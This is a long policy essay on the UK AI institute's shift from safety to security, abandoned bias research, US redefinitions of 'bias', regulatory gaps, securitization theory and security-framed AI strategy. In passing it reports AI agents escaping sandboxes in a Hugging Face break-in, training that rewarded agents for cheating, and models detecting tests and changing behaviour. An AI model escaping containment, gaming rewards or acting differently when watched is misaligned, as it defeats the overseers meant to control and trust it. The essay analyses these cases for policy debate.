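British police can use a face-matching algorithm to compare a photograph of an unknown person with images in the police national database. In February 2026, Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), told the committee about a Home Office report on this algorithm. The report had found that false positives, which are matches with the wrong person, were more common for black people and for women, with rates of up to 9.9% for black women. At that rate, a thousand searches for black women who were not in the database would produce about 99 wrong matches, each of which could lead the police to an innocent person.

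Stephenson also described, in the uncorrected transcript *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), a kind of unfairness that no test of the algorithm would find. Police in London had used live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by, much more in areas with larger minority-ethnic populations. Used this way, even a perfectly accurate system would check some communities more often than others.

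She also described how HMRC, the British tax authority, had used AI to look for people who kept claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the claimants had not left permanently. Some may have flown out and come home over the Irish land border, and others had never taken their flight. This was a serious failure, but Stephenson did not claim that it affected one group more than another, so it is evidence of error rather than bias.

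The best-known American case is COMPAS, a program that some courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites the news organisation ProPublica's finding that black defendants were nearly twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged as high-risk. Defendants could not inspect the algorithm because its maker treated it as a trade secret.

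Cases like these show that biased systems do damage. They are weaker evidence that the public lost protection in February 2025, because programs that match faces or score defendants are not frontier models. The UK institute was never responsible for checking police or tax software, and it probably would not have examined any of these systems under its old name.

### What the UK institute gave up

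The institute had published little on bias, and Meyer's description of its earlier interest in misinformation and bias as a "partial focus" is fair. Its clearest published result on bias was the career-advice experiment, and it had stopped mentioning bias in descriptions of its research months before it was renamed. The work had therefore almost stopped by the time ministers ruled it out.

The institute also still studies harms to ordinary people, such as fraud and emotional dependence on chatbots, so critics are wrong if they mean that it now works only on spies and weapons. It dropped a narrower subject, whether AI treats some groups less fairly than others.

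The more important loss may be the work the institute never got to do. When public bodies build services on general-purpose models, as the government is doing with Anthropic for its GOV.UK assistant, a bias in one model can appear in many services at once. Universities can look for such a bias after the model is on sale, but the institute often sees models earlier and can ask the developer to fix them before anyone relies on them.

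### Unfair treatment and limits on speech

The government's phrase "bias or freedom of speech" joins two different problems. Bias, as the institute had studied it, means that a system treats people differently for a bad reason. Freedom of speech concerns what a system will say or let its users say. A system can have one problem without the other. For example, a chatbot could treat all its users alike but refuse to discuss immigration, and a chatbot that will discuss anything could still give lower marks to essays by students with foreign names.

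Unfair treatment and limits on speech also need different tests. A researcher can test for unfair treatment by writing the same request twice, changing only the student's name or the parents' income, and comparing the answers. Testing for limits on speech requires asking about disputed subjects and deciding which refusals or opinions are unreasonable, so this test depends much more on the researcher's own politics.

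Discrimination and limits on speech sometimes overlap. A filter meant to remove abuse might delete harmless posts in one group's dialect, which would be both. But most discrimination, such as an employer using a program that rejects applicants because of their race, has nothing to do with free expression. British law forbids that kind of hiring discrimination.

The subjects that the government gave the institute in 2023 included misinformation but not freedom of speech. Work against misinformation can threaten free speech if officials start to treat lawful opinions as falsehoods, and ministers may have had this in mind. But by naming bias alongside freedom of speech, they made discrimination sound like another dispute about opinions.

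### How "bias" changed its meaning in Washington

American officials went further and gave "bias" a new meaning. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent new terms to its research partners in the AI Safety Institute Consortium. Under the old agreement, NIST had encouraged them to help find and correct discrimination based on gender, race, age or wealth. In the new one, it removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". One researcher, speaking anonymously, feared that discriminatory systems would go unchecked.

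NIST could not use the agreement to stop a university from spending the university's own money on studying discrimination. But NIST's partners could see from the agreement which work the agency now wanted, four months before the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk.

Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* followed on 23 July 2025. It required agencies to look for two qualities when buying a language model. "Truth-seeking" models give accurate answers and admit uncertainty, and "ideologically neutral" ones do not slant their answers towards a doctrine. If a supplier broke these terms and did not fix the problem, the agency could end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. The order covered only government purchases, so companies could still sell other models to the public.

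Like Vance in Paris, Trump complained about AI-generated pictures of historical figures. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, America's founders and others. The complaint was reasonable, since a pupil who asks for a picture of George Washington should get a recognisable one. But Trump also listed "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideological concepts that developers should keep out of their models. A warning that a hiring program had absorbed old prejudices from its training data would use the first of these concepts. In earlier documents that warning was a reason to correct the program, but under the order a supplier might worry that the correction would count as bias.

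The order mentions discrimination by race or sex in its definition of diversity, equity and inclusion, where the phrase most naturally refers to models that favour minorities or women.

| Document | What "bias" means | Response |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute's paper on testing, February 2024 | Different advice for people from different backgrounds | Test models and publish the result |
| British announcement, February 2025 | Not defined, but paired with freedom of speech | Leave it to others |
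| NIST's old agreement with its partners | Discrimination by gender, race, age or wealth | Develop tools to find and correct it |
| NIST's new agreement, March 2025 | "Ideological bias" | Reduce it |
| Trump's order, July 2025 | Political slant, above all towards diversity, equity and inclusion | Buy only neutral models |

The British and American governments treated bias differently, although they are often said to have dropped it together. Kyle told his scientists not to judge bias at all. Trump's officials wanted it judged by a new standard, and they later applied a version of that standard to a foreign company's models when CAISI counted Chinese Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek's answers.

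### The case for leaving bias to regulators

The British government answers its critics by pointing to existing law. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the committee in February 2026 that a company has the same legal duties whether it uses AI or an older statistical method (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). On this view, a landlord who turns away tenants because of their race breaks the law whether he does it himself or uses a chatbot to do it.

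Three regulators already deal with the subjects that the institute gave up:

- The EHRC enforces the Equality Act, which covers employers and service providers. It can demand the data behind a system that seems to discriminate.
- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates the use of personal data throughout the economy. It has published guidance on bias, and is gaining powers to compel witnesses and to make companies pay for independent technical reports.
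- Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. It has about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, and was investigating the social network X over its chatbot, Grok.

A regulator can investigate, and some can impose large fines. The institute has none of these powers. If it had found that a model discriminated, it could only have asked the developer to change the model. The ICO told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

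There is also a good argument, which Kyle made in Munich, that scientists should not decide what counts as bias. COMPAS shows why. Its maker, then called Northpointe, replied to ProPublica that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. Both sides could be right. Suppose 50 out of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in another. A program flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of whom reoffend, and 20 in the second, 16 of whom reoffend. A flag is correct 80% of the time in each group. But among people who do not reoffend, the program wrongly flags 20% of the first group (10 of 50) and only 5% of the second (4 of 80).

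When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program cannot make its flags equally reliable for both and also make each kind of mistake equally common in both groups. Choosing which measure matters most is a moral and legal decision, so it makes sense to leave it to Parliament, regulators and courts. That is no reason for the institute to stop measuring, since its scientists can report all the figures and let others choose.

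The argument is stronger on speech. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the committee that Parliament had deliberately left content that is legal but harmful to adults out of the Online Safety Act. If elected politicians chose not to give a regulator power over such content, a research team with no legal powers has little justification for deciding which lawful opinions a chatbot may express. The team might also lose the trust of whichever party disliked its decisions, and with it political support for its work on weapons.

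### What the regulators have been able to do

The regulators have used their powers. The EHRC supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log in to work because the company's facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise him. In its reply, the government promises to handle cases like this. But Stephenson said that the driver had struggled to find any way to complain short of going to court, which he could not have afforded without the commission's help.

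The commission cannot help many people in this way. Its budget has stood at £17.1 million since 2012, which Stephenson called a 35% cut over ten years, and it expected only a small increase in the next financial year. The government had promised regulators that it would discuss their need for AI expertise with them before its spending review. "That did not happen for us," she said. She thought the EHRC's main problem with bias was a lack of capacity rather than powers.

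In other areas, regulators lack the legal powers to act. Ofcom can act on false information only if it is criminal, such as foreign interference in an election, or covered by the Act's protections for children. Breeze knew of no British body that regulates legal misinformation outside those protections. The Human Rights Act applies to public bodies but not to private companies. William Malcolm of the ICO accepted that questions remained about how to regulate the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products.

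None of the three can block a new AI product before it goes on sale. Narayan described a division of labour in which regulators enforce the law after release, while the AI Security Institute examines the most advanced models beforehand and helps developers reduce the risks. This system works for chemical weapons, which the institute tests for, but leaves a gap on bias, because the government has told the institute, the only body in Narayan's account that studies these models before release, to focus on other things.

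Kyle had offered a substitute in his letter of February 2025, writing that his department was dealing with bias through work on AI assurance (checking that systems are trustworthy) and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported new ways of reducing discrimination. In a later written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister referred to the challenge in the past tense, saying that it had helped the EHRC and the ICO with their guidance and that the institute's work on safeguards complemented it.

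Chi Onwurah, who had received Kyle's letter, asked Narayan a year later whether the government had checked existing regulation for gaps. He said he had seen no analysis that covered all of AI. His department had found one gap, some chatbots that fell outside the Online Safety Act, and was seeking powers to close it. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had looked for gaps in their own areas. Ministers were therefore relying on existing law to cover bias without having checked that it did so everywhere.

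### The human rights committee's report

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights credited the government with important steps against some risks, "especially around national security", but found the law on AI "patchy and confused". The committee had heard about systems that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority-ethnic people, and others that flagged workers for discipline without good reason. People often do not know that AI has influenced a decision about them, so they cannot challenge it.

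The committee believes the law puts responsibility on the wrong companies. A small recruitment firm that uses a biased model may be liable for the result, even though it cannot see how the model works, while the large company that built the model can pass the liability on. The committee also pointed out in its press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that regulators cannot test systems before release or block dangerous ones, and that developers deal with the AI Security Institute only voluntarily.

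This strongly supports the critics' claim that people lack protection from biased AI, but it is weaker evidence that the name change is to blame. Most of the gaps the committee described already existed when the institute's remit included bias, because the institute had no legal powers then either.

The committee called for an AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems, and for a single independent regulator with the power to punish wrongdoing. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counted 20 recommendations, including duties on developers to look for risks to human rights and a ban on systems that infer people's emotions. The committee also wanted to ban the development of some very powerful systems, such as artificial superintelligence. Its members evidently thought Parliament could protect people from both discrimination and extreme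 risks.

Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, doubted that a single regulator could know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services. Stephenson had told the committee that the government should first give existing regulators enough money to do their work and cooperate. That funding would help with cases such as the delivery driver's, but it would not let anyone stop a biased system before release.

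Narayan had told the committee in February that he saw no reason to change the institute's legal status, because it already had better access to unreleased models than any similar body. The government's formal reply to the report was due by 14 November 2026, but three days later Ludlam and her colleagues still described it as forthcoming.

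## The case from securitization theory: what happens when a risk is declared a security threat

Critics of the narrower British remit worried about the harms the institute stopped studying. Some international relations scholars worry instead about the dangers that governments do treat as security threats. Their theory of securitization holds that calling something a security threat changes how a government handles it, often leading to more secrecy, urgency and control by a few officials. If they are right, the new vocabulary could do damage even where scientists kept running the same tests.

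### How an issue becomes a security issue

Ole Wæver, a founder of the Copenhagen School, developed the theory by studying Europe during the Cold War. Communist governments in the East could describe almost any contact with the West as a danger to the state, and then use any means to stop it. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver (1995) compared saying "security" to making a promise or naming a ship, because saying the words performs the act. Officials who call a development a security problem claim "a special right" to block it by whatever means they think necessary.

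In 1998 Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned this idea into a general scheme in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. A speaker presents something as an existential threat to a "referent object", the thing supposedly in danger, and thereby wins "endorsement of emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*). For example, a prime minister might say that a terrorist group threatens the nation's survival and ask for power to detain suspects without trial.

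The speech itself is only a "securitizing move". It succeeds if an audience accepts the claim, but Buzan and his colleagues said little about how to recognise acceptance. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, uses the 2003 invasion of Iraq to illustrate the problem. Tony Blair did not persuade the British public, but he won the vote in Parliament. The review therefore advises scholars to look for the "enabling audience", the audience whose agreement lets the speaker act.

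Later scholars, such as Didier Bigo, focused less on speeches and more on the routine work of police officers, border guards and intelligence officers. As these professionals share databases and habits of thought, they come to treat migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as parts of one problem, without anyone having to declare an emergency. Governments have created waiting zones inside airports through ordinary laws, which is one reason these scholars do not accept exceptional measures as the test of securitization.

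Wæver wanted "less security, more politics!", meaning that governments should return issues to ordinary argument and bargaining, which he called desecuritization. During the détente of the 1970s and 1980s, Western politicians tried to reassure Eastern governments so that those governments had fewer excuses to treat social contact as a threat.

Wæver's discussion of the environment comes closest to the argument about AI. Campaigners in the 1980s hoped that the phrase "environmental security" would win pollution the urgency and money given to military threats. Wæver doubted that the label fitted, because security had always been about one will trying to override another, whereas environmental damage is usually unintended. He also worried that the label favours a centralised response by the state and encourages people to blame other countries and overlook what their own is doing. Buzan leaned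 towards making producers and consumers pay for environmental damage, rather than giving the state emergency powers.

### Two announcements in the terms of the theory

The table applies the scheme to Kyle's Munich speech, Lutnick's announcement of CAISI, and a 2023 statement on extinction by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

| | Kyle, February 2025 | Lutnick, June 2025 | Extinction statement, 2023 |
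|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | British technology secretary | American Commerce secretary | Leading AI researchers and the heads of three AI companies |
| Threat | Hackers, criminals, AI-assisted weapons, loss of control | Adversaries' AI systems; burdensome regulation | Advanced AI itself |
| Threatened object | The British public and economy | American leadership and national security | Humanity |
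| Audience | Security officials, allies and AI companies; later, Parliament | AI companies, the American public, foreign governments | Governments and the public everywhere |
| Measures | A new name, a criminal misuse team, defence partnerships | Voluntary tests and standards, scrutiny of foreign models, opposition to foreign rules | None specified beyond making the risk a priority |

Kyle made about half of a securitizing move. He described grave dangers, including AI that escapes human control, but did not ask for any power that ordinary rules would have denied him. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* found two kinds of language about AI in 25 texts from government agencies, technical organisations and the media. One kind names adversaries and justifies extraordinary measures, while the other describes risks and recommends prevention through normal regulation. Kyle combined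 the two, naming adversaries but recommending prevention.

It is hard to tell whether Kyle's audience accepted the claim, because he hardly needed it to. He could rename the institute by announcement and write to Parliament ten days later. The companies' consent mattered more, since only they could supply unreleased models, and they continued to do so. Kyle therefore did not securitize AI by the standard of the 1998 book, but he went further by Bigo's standard, because the institute's scientists now work with a defence laboratory and the Home Office, and the institute groups fraud, weapons and runaway systems together under security.

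Kyle instead left bias to regulators and courts, the ordinary politics that Wæver preferred. Critics who thought this demoted the issue assumed that issues on the security agenda are the important ones, an assumption Wæver thought people should question. But the gaps in the regulators' powers show that ordinary politics can also neglect a problem.

Lutnick securitized foreign AI by presenting adversaries' systems as possible carriers of backdoors and hostile influence, while desecuritizing the American industry. His complaint that national security had served as a disguise for censorship closely resembles Wæver's warning that power holders can use the security label to gain control of an issue, yet Lutnick used that label for his own standards.

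The move against foreign AI had some success inside the government, where CAISI began examining DeepSeek's models. It did not lead to the emergency measures described in the 1998 scheme, since Lutnick's list did not include a ban on foreign systems.

### When the threatened object is humanity

The signatories of the 2023 statement wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. *Taking control* (2023), a paper on policies against extinction, quotes the statement and cites Ian Hogarth, who became the first chair of the British institute that year. Hogarth had written of "God-like AI" and wanted to stop the race to build it. He stayed on as chair when the institute's name changed from "safety" to "security".

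Buzan and Wæver call a claim of this kind macrosecuritization, because the threatened object is larger than any state. *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* recalls the school's view that securitization works best between states and similar groups, partly because a claim about the whole world has difficulty finding an audience. A prime minister can ask parliament to vote for war, but no comparable body can accept a claim about extinction and authorise a response on behalf of humanity.

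Such claims have a poor record. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, concluded that none of the many attempts to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change had yet succeeded. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why states repeatedly fail to act against threats to human survival. According to his dissertation abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, the most important factor was whether the great powers agreed or were rivals.

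*Against Aschenbrenner* applies Sears's work to AI. It replies to Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* and accuses him of promoting "national securitisation", in which a state takes extraordinary measures to defend itself, often through military force and deterrence. It argues that such a story makes the dangerous world it describes more likely, because governments that expect a race will prepare for one, and their rivals will notice.

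The 2023 statement gained more acceptance than Sears's theory might suggest. Within months, the United States and China had both signed the Bletchley Declaration. But the new institutes had no power to stop a release, so governments had accepted the warning but not emergency measures. The speeches of 2025 again focused on protecting nations rather than humanity, although Kyle's warning about loss of control extended beyond nations. In November 2026, Burnham revived the claim about a threat to humanity, while Trump saw no need for international guardrails, which fits Sears's account of great-power rivalry.

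Success would also have dangers. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) responds to Sears's earlier proposal for a policy of that name and asks whether it would safeguard humanity or globalise power. The question applies to AI because someone would have to exercise any emergency powers that governments created on humanity's behalf.

### Khlaaf and West's argument about safety standards

In April 2025 two researchers at the AI Now Institute argued that talk of national security was already lowering safety standards. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, do not build on Wæver, but they describe something like his exceptional measures. In their account the emergency is an arms race with China, and it serves to excuse people from the rules of safety engineering. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

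1. A system is safe only in relation to a threshold, a level of risk above which somebody must act.
2. In a democracy the public and its representatives decide how much risk to accept, and engineers measure whether a system stays within the limit.
3. No government or international body has set such thresholds for AI.
4. AI companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap with their own judgement, which they justify by an arms race and by speculative existential risks.
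5. They use the terms of safety engineering for weaker methods, which cannot show that a particular military system is safe enough.
6. Armed forces that rely on these methods will deploy systems that fail often and are easy to attack.

Khlaaf and West conclude that haste in the name of national security makes the country less secure.

The first two premises come from Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped develop the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Starr proposed that nuclear power should never expose people to more risk than they accept in everyday life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought an expert's job in a democracy ended with calculating the risk. The example is well chosen because Starr worked during a real arms race and supported the use of the bomb, yet he did not think the Soviet threat excused engineers from public limits.

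Engineers also express thresholds as Safety Integrity Levels. Level 4, the strictest, allows a safety function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, while level 1 allows up to one failure in ten. In CAISI's jailbreak test, the American reference models complied with 8% of requests. If refusing is the safety function, that failure rate falls within level 1. The comparison is rough because the scale is based on faults that occur by chance, whereas a criminal will repeat whichever request works.

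For the fifth premise, Khlaaf and West compare how AI companies and other fields use several terms. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. They object that Google DeepMind uses safety cases to set its targets, when a safety case should show that a system meets a target derived from a limit society has already accepted. In cyber-security, red-teaming means staging an attack on an organisation to see whether it notices and responds, but AI companies use the word for getting a model to produce harmful answers. General benchmarks don't test a model for a specific use, so a high score on puzzles shows very little about whether it can identify a military target. Aviation authorities, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no regulator certifies "vehicles" in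 general.

They also blame this loose use of "safety" for Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing" in his Paris speech. In the same passage, he called for reliable power plants, which depend on the safety engineering he seemed to be rejecting. But Vance had other objections to "safety" and would probably have dismissed it however AI researchers defined it.

The argument is strongest for military systems. The US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations. Each model that a defence department connects to its networks gives attackers another way in, so a government that rushes AI into service to improve security may weaken it.

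It is weaker on the British institute, which Khlaaf and West mention in a single sentence, grouping it with a US Defense Department task force as a body that evaluates general capabilities instead of using established methods. But the institute tests whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, and it has never certified any system as safe. Its tests would mislead an army only if the army treated the results as approval to use a system. Khlaaf feared this outcome when the institute announced its defence partnership.

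The fourth premise also groups together people who disagree. Hogarth warned of extinction because he wanted the race to stop, not to excuse speeding it up. Khlaaf and West dismissed as speculative the idea that models might act against their operators' safeguards, but they wrote fifteen months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Since that incident, a test of whether agents stay inside their sandboxes measures a failure that has happened.

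### Secrecy, public debate and zero-sum thinking

The theory would be more useful if it predicted what happens after a risk is declared a security threat. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of human-level AI, expects political struggles over whether such work stays commercial and open or becomes "securitized, classified, zero-sum". Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) reports a related worry in the Copenhagen School, that responses will escalate beyond legal limits. Its example is the security dilemma, in which one state takes precautions, others cannot tell whether they are defensive, and everybody ends up less secure. These fears suggest three things to look for after the institutions' renaming: more secrecy, less public debate, and a tendency to treat another country's gain as a loss.

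The evidence on secrecy is mixed. The British institute keeps some of its work from the public, but its weapons tests already relied on secret knowledge in 2023, so the secrecy is partly due to the subject matter. CAISI published its DeepSeek results. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the British institute's testing software, Inspect, is open source and that other national institutes and independent evaluators use it.

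Some of the secrecy also has nothing to do with governments. Rost separates secrecy that disclosure could fix, such as a company's trade secrets, from a harder kind that it could not, in which a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. For military AI, Khlaaf and West fear both that companies will conceal how a model works and that armed forces will conceal how they use it.

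The prediction in its simple form, that public debate closes down once officials say "security", was wrong here. British MPs and peers held a long inquiry into AI and human rights, and in November 2026 the American centre invited public comments on how to test whether a model helps people cause harm, a subject it might have been expected to keep confidential. Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in probably stimulated much of the debate, so it might have been livelier still without the security framing, though nobody can observe that alternative.

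Zero-sum thinking is easier to find, at least in Washington. Several of the tasks Lutnick gave CAISI amount to competing with other countries. In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. Britain was an ally, and its institute had "security" in its name. The companies restored access after 17 days, so the episode shows that the White House was willing to put allies second, but not that this was settled policy. The renaming probably did not cause such thinking, since Biden's officials had also wanted to maintain American leadership.

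### Objections to using the theory here

The most obvious objection is that voluntary testing is hardly an exceptional measure. Neither Kyle nor Lutnick suspended a law or compelled a company to do anything. Scholars who follow Bigo would reply that routine cooperation with police and defence staff matters more than emergency powers. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If securitization needs neither a dramatic speech nor an unusual measure, almost any government study of AI-assisted fraud would count as securitization. The reply would be more convincing with evidence that this cooperation had changed a decision, for instance that the institute had recommended surveillance where it would once have recommended changing how a model is trained.

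*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, finds a related limit in securitization theory, which explains well why AI reached the security agenda but offers "limited insight" into what different governments then do about it. To explain their responses, the paper looks at the habits of each government's institutions. The same limit applies to Britain and the United States. Both spoke of security in 2025, but Britain continued to fund work on alignment while the United States promised to fight foreign regulation.

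Another objection is that some threats are real. A model that can help a novice make a nerve agent is dangerous whether or not a government declares it a security threat. Wæver accepted that a country facing an invading army needs military strength, and that an unintended threat can be as serious as a deliberate one. But he argued that a serious danger can still be better handled outside the security field. For AI, that might mean making developers pay for the damage their systems cause, much as Buzan wanted polluters to pay.

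But Wæver also wrote that, by definition, "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". This definition lets scholars study how leaders win support without deciding whether those leaders are right, but it doesn't help ministers decide which warnings to believe. *'Securitization' revisited* opens with George W. Bush's success in persuading most Americans that Saddam Hussein had usable weapons of mass destruction. The theory can explain how Bush persuaded them, but it took inspectors to establish that the weapons were not there. The nearest equivalent for claims about AI is the testing that the two institutes do.

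## The case for security language as a strategy for AI safety

Some people who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI welcome security language, which securitization theorists distrust. They expect officials who ignore warnings about "AI safety" to act on warnings about spies, terrorists and rival states. They also think many defences against these threats make accidents and loss of control less likely. Some are convinced that AI is a national security problem, while others use the wording mainly because they think politicians will receive it better.

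### Believers in the security analysis

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, before he published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people, might arrive around 2027. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he warned that American AI companies guarded their research little better than ordinary start-ups. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security among them, rated its own security at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. He expected China to obtain key ideas behind AGI within 12 to 24 months unless the companies improved their security.

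Aschenbrenner worried about China stealing a model's weights partly because of the effect on safety. If China caught up this way, both countries would have to rush. He thought an American lead of one or two years would leave reasonable time for safety work, while a lead of one or two months would leave none.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also recommends viewing AI "through a national security lens". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company with American defence contracts. The paper identifies three threats to a state: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. Including uncontrolled AI makes loss of control a job for security officials even when no enemy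 has caused it.

Others who share this outlook work on specific weaknesses. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from today's components could put Chinese "trojan horses" inside its own data centres. The SL5 Task Force, a group of more than 50 people from AI companies, national security and engineering, is planning defences strong enough to resist the most capable states. Its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that a "safe future" depends on securing and containing frontier AI. One of the group's leaders said in *Security*, a talk for the safety organisation FAR.AI, that the group aimed to give American companies the option of such protection within three years.

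Aschenbrenner seems sincere, since his recommendations would be unpopular with the companies he hopes to protect. He wants AGI researchers to work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave. His forecast could still be wrong. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the essay's case for imminent AGI depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. An emergency programme on this scale makes much less sense if AGI is decades away.

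### Choosing words for the audience

Other advocates tailored their arguments to their audience. *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advised safety groups to "lean into" goals they shared with the incoming Trump administration. Closer monitoring of chip supply chains, for example, could reduce smuggling to China and teach officials how to oversee AI. The post suggested the Defense Department as a future ally because it has far more money than the Commerce Department and Republicans are less likely to cut its budget.

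This advice affects policy as well as wording. The post also recommended that new projects at least avoid measures that clearly conflict with American security and economic interests, and it said treaties purely about AI safety were unlikely to succeed. Advocates who follow this advice would have to stop asking for an international pause, though it may get them meetings at the Pentagon.

In Britain, Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* praised the institute's new name for similar reasons. It argued that work on bias was important but politically hopeless for now, and that the word "security" might keep the rest of the institute's work out of partisan conflict. It predicted that other governments would follow and that people would talk much less about "AI safety". The prediction was only partly right, since the American government chose neither word and Burnham was talking about safety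 again in 2026.

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, used the security argument both because it believed it and because it suited the audience. *Making a conservative case for alignment* describes months of meetings between the company's staff and Republican congressional staff, members of the House AI task force and think-tank researchers. AE Studio's staff argued that an AI nobody controls would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese AI would. But they advised others against "feigning allegiance" and wanted genuine conservatives to make the case, though over 98% of the alignment researchers and effective altruists in the company's survey did not identify as conservative.

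A campaign's origins can give opponents a reason to dismiss it, even if its supporters are sincere. More than 60 figures loyal to Trump, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter from the campaign Humans First asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. But the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced the campaign to effective altruism, a movement with few conservatives. The newspaper also quoted an accusation that the wider movement hired Republicans to claim bipartisan support.

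### From foreign threats to safer AI

The argument for security language starts from the claim that officials move quickly when they see a threat to the nation. Aschenbrenner's example is the spring of 2020, when Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks of the first serious alarm about Covid. This supports his claim about speed but weakens the case for talking about enemies, because a virus is not an adversary and people took Covid seriously when the danger was close and visible.

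Another argument is that security agencies have money, expertise and facilities that AI companies lack. They can vet staff, guard data centres and have the National Security Agency attack a company's defences to find weaknesses. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that, even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI if this were its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could reduce the chance to below 10%.

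The conclusion depends most on a third claim, that defences against people also work against misaligned AI. An air gap, which cuts a computer off from outside networks, can stop a hacker from getting in and an AI agent from getting out. Requiring several people to approve code before it runs could stop both a spy and an AI system trying to change its own safeguards. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this claim, because stricter isolation would have made the agents' escape much harder.

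However, an air gap can't correct training that sometimes rewarded those agents for cheating, and security can hinder safety work. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, protection against the most capable states would greatly slow both safety research and work on new abilities. Safety researchers need to experiment on the same closely guarded models. Aschenbrenner thinks keeping secrets from China is worth a 10% slowdown, but he compares American progress with Chinese progress and doesn't consider whether safety research would lose more time than the work it is supposed to keep up with.

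### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy based on fear of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop better AI without people. In their example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies only sped up overall progress tenfold, they would fit a decade of development into a year. The state running this project might lose control of the resulting AI, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Either outcome would endanger its rivals, so they would have a reason to stop the project.

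A state could disable a rival's threatening AI project in stages. It might begin by spying on the developers, then secretly damage the training process so that the finished model performs badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that discourages nuclear war. Because each state can expect its rivals to disable a threatening project, none has much to gain from starting one. They believe this standoff already exists between the AI superpowers, though states need to recognise it.

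To prevent a cyberattack from growing into a war, states would make clear which actions they might take and in what order. They would build large data centres away from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody bombed a data centre used only for everyday services such as office chatbots. They would also agree not to make their data centres invulnerable, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972.

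The comparison with nuclear deterrence has several weak points. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that would be hard to miss, whereas under MAIM it must act before the harm, based on its judgement of research inside another country's computers. It might mistake a commercial training run for a bid for supremacy, or overlook a real bid. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could check a site and report only whether it followed the rules, but they admit this is speculative.

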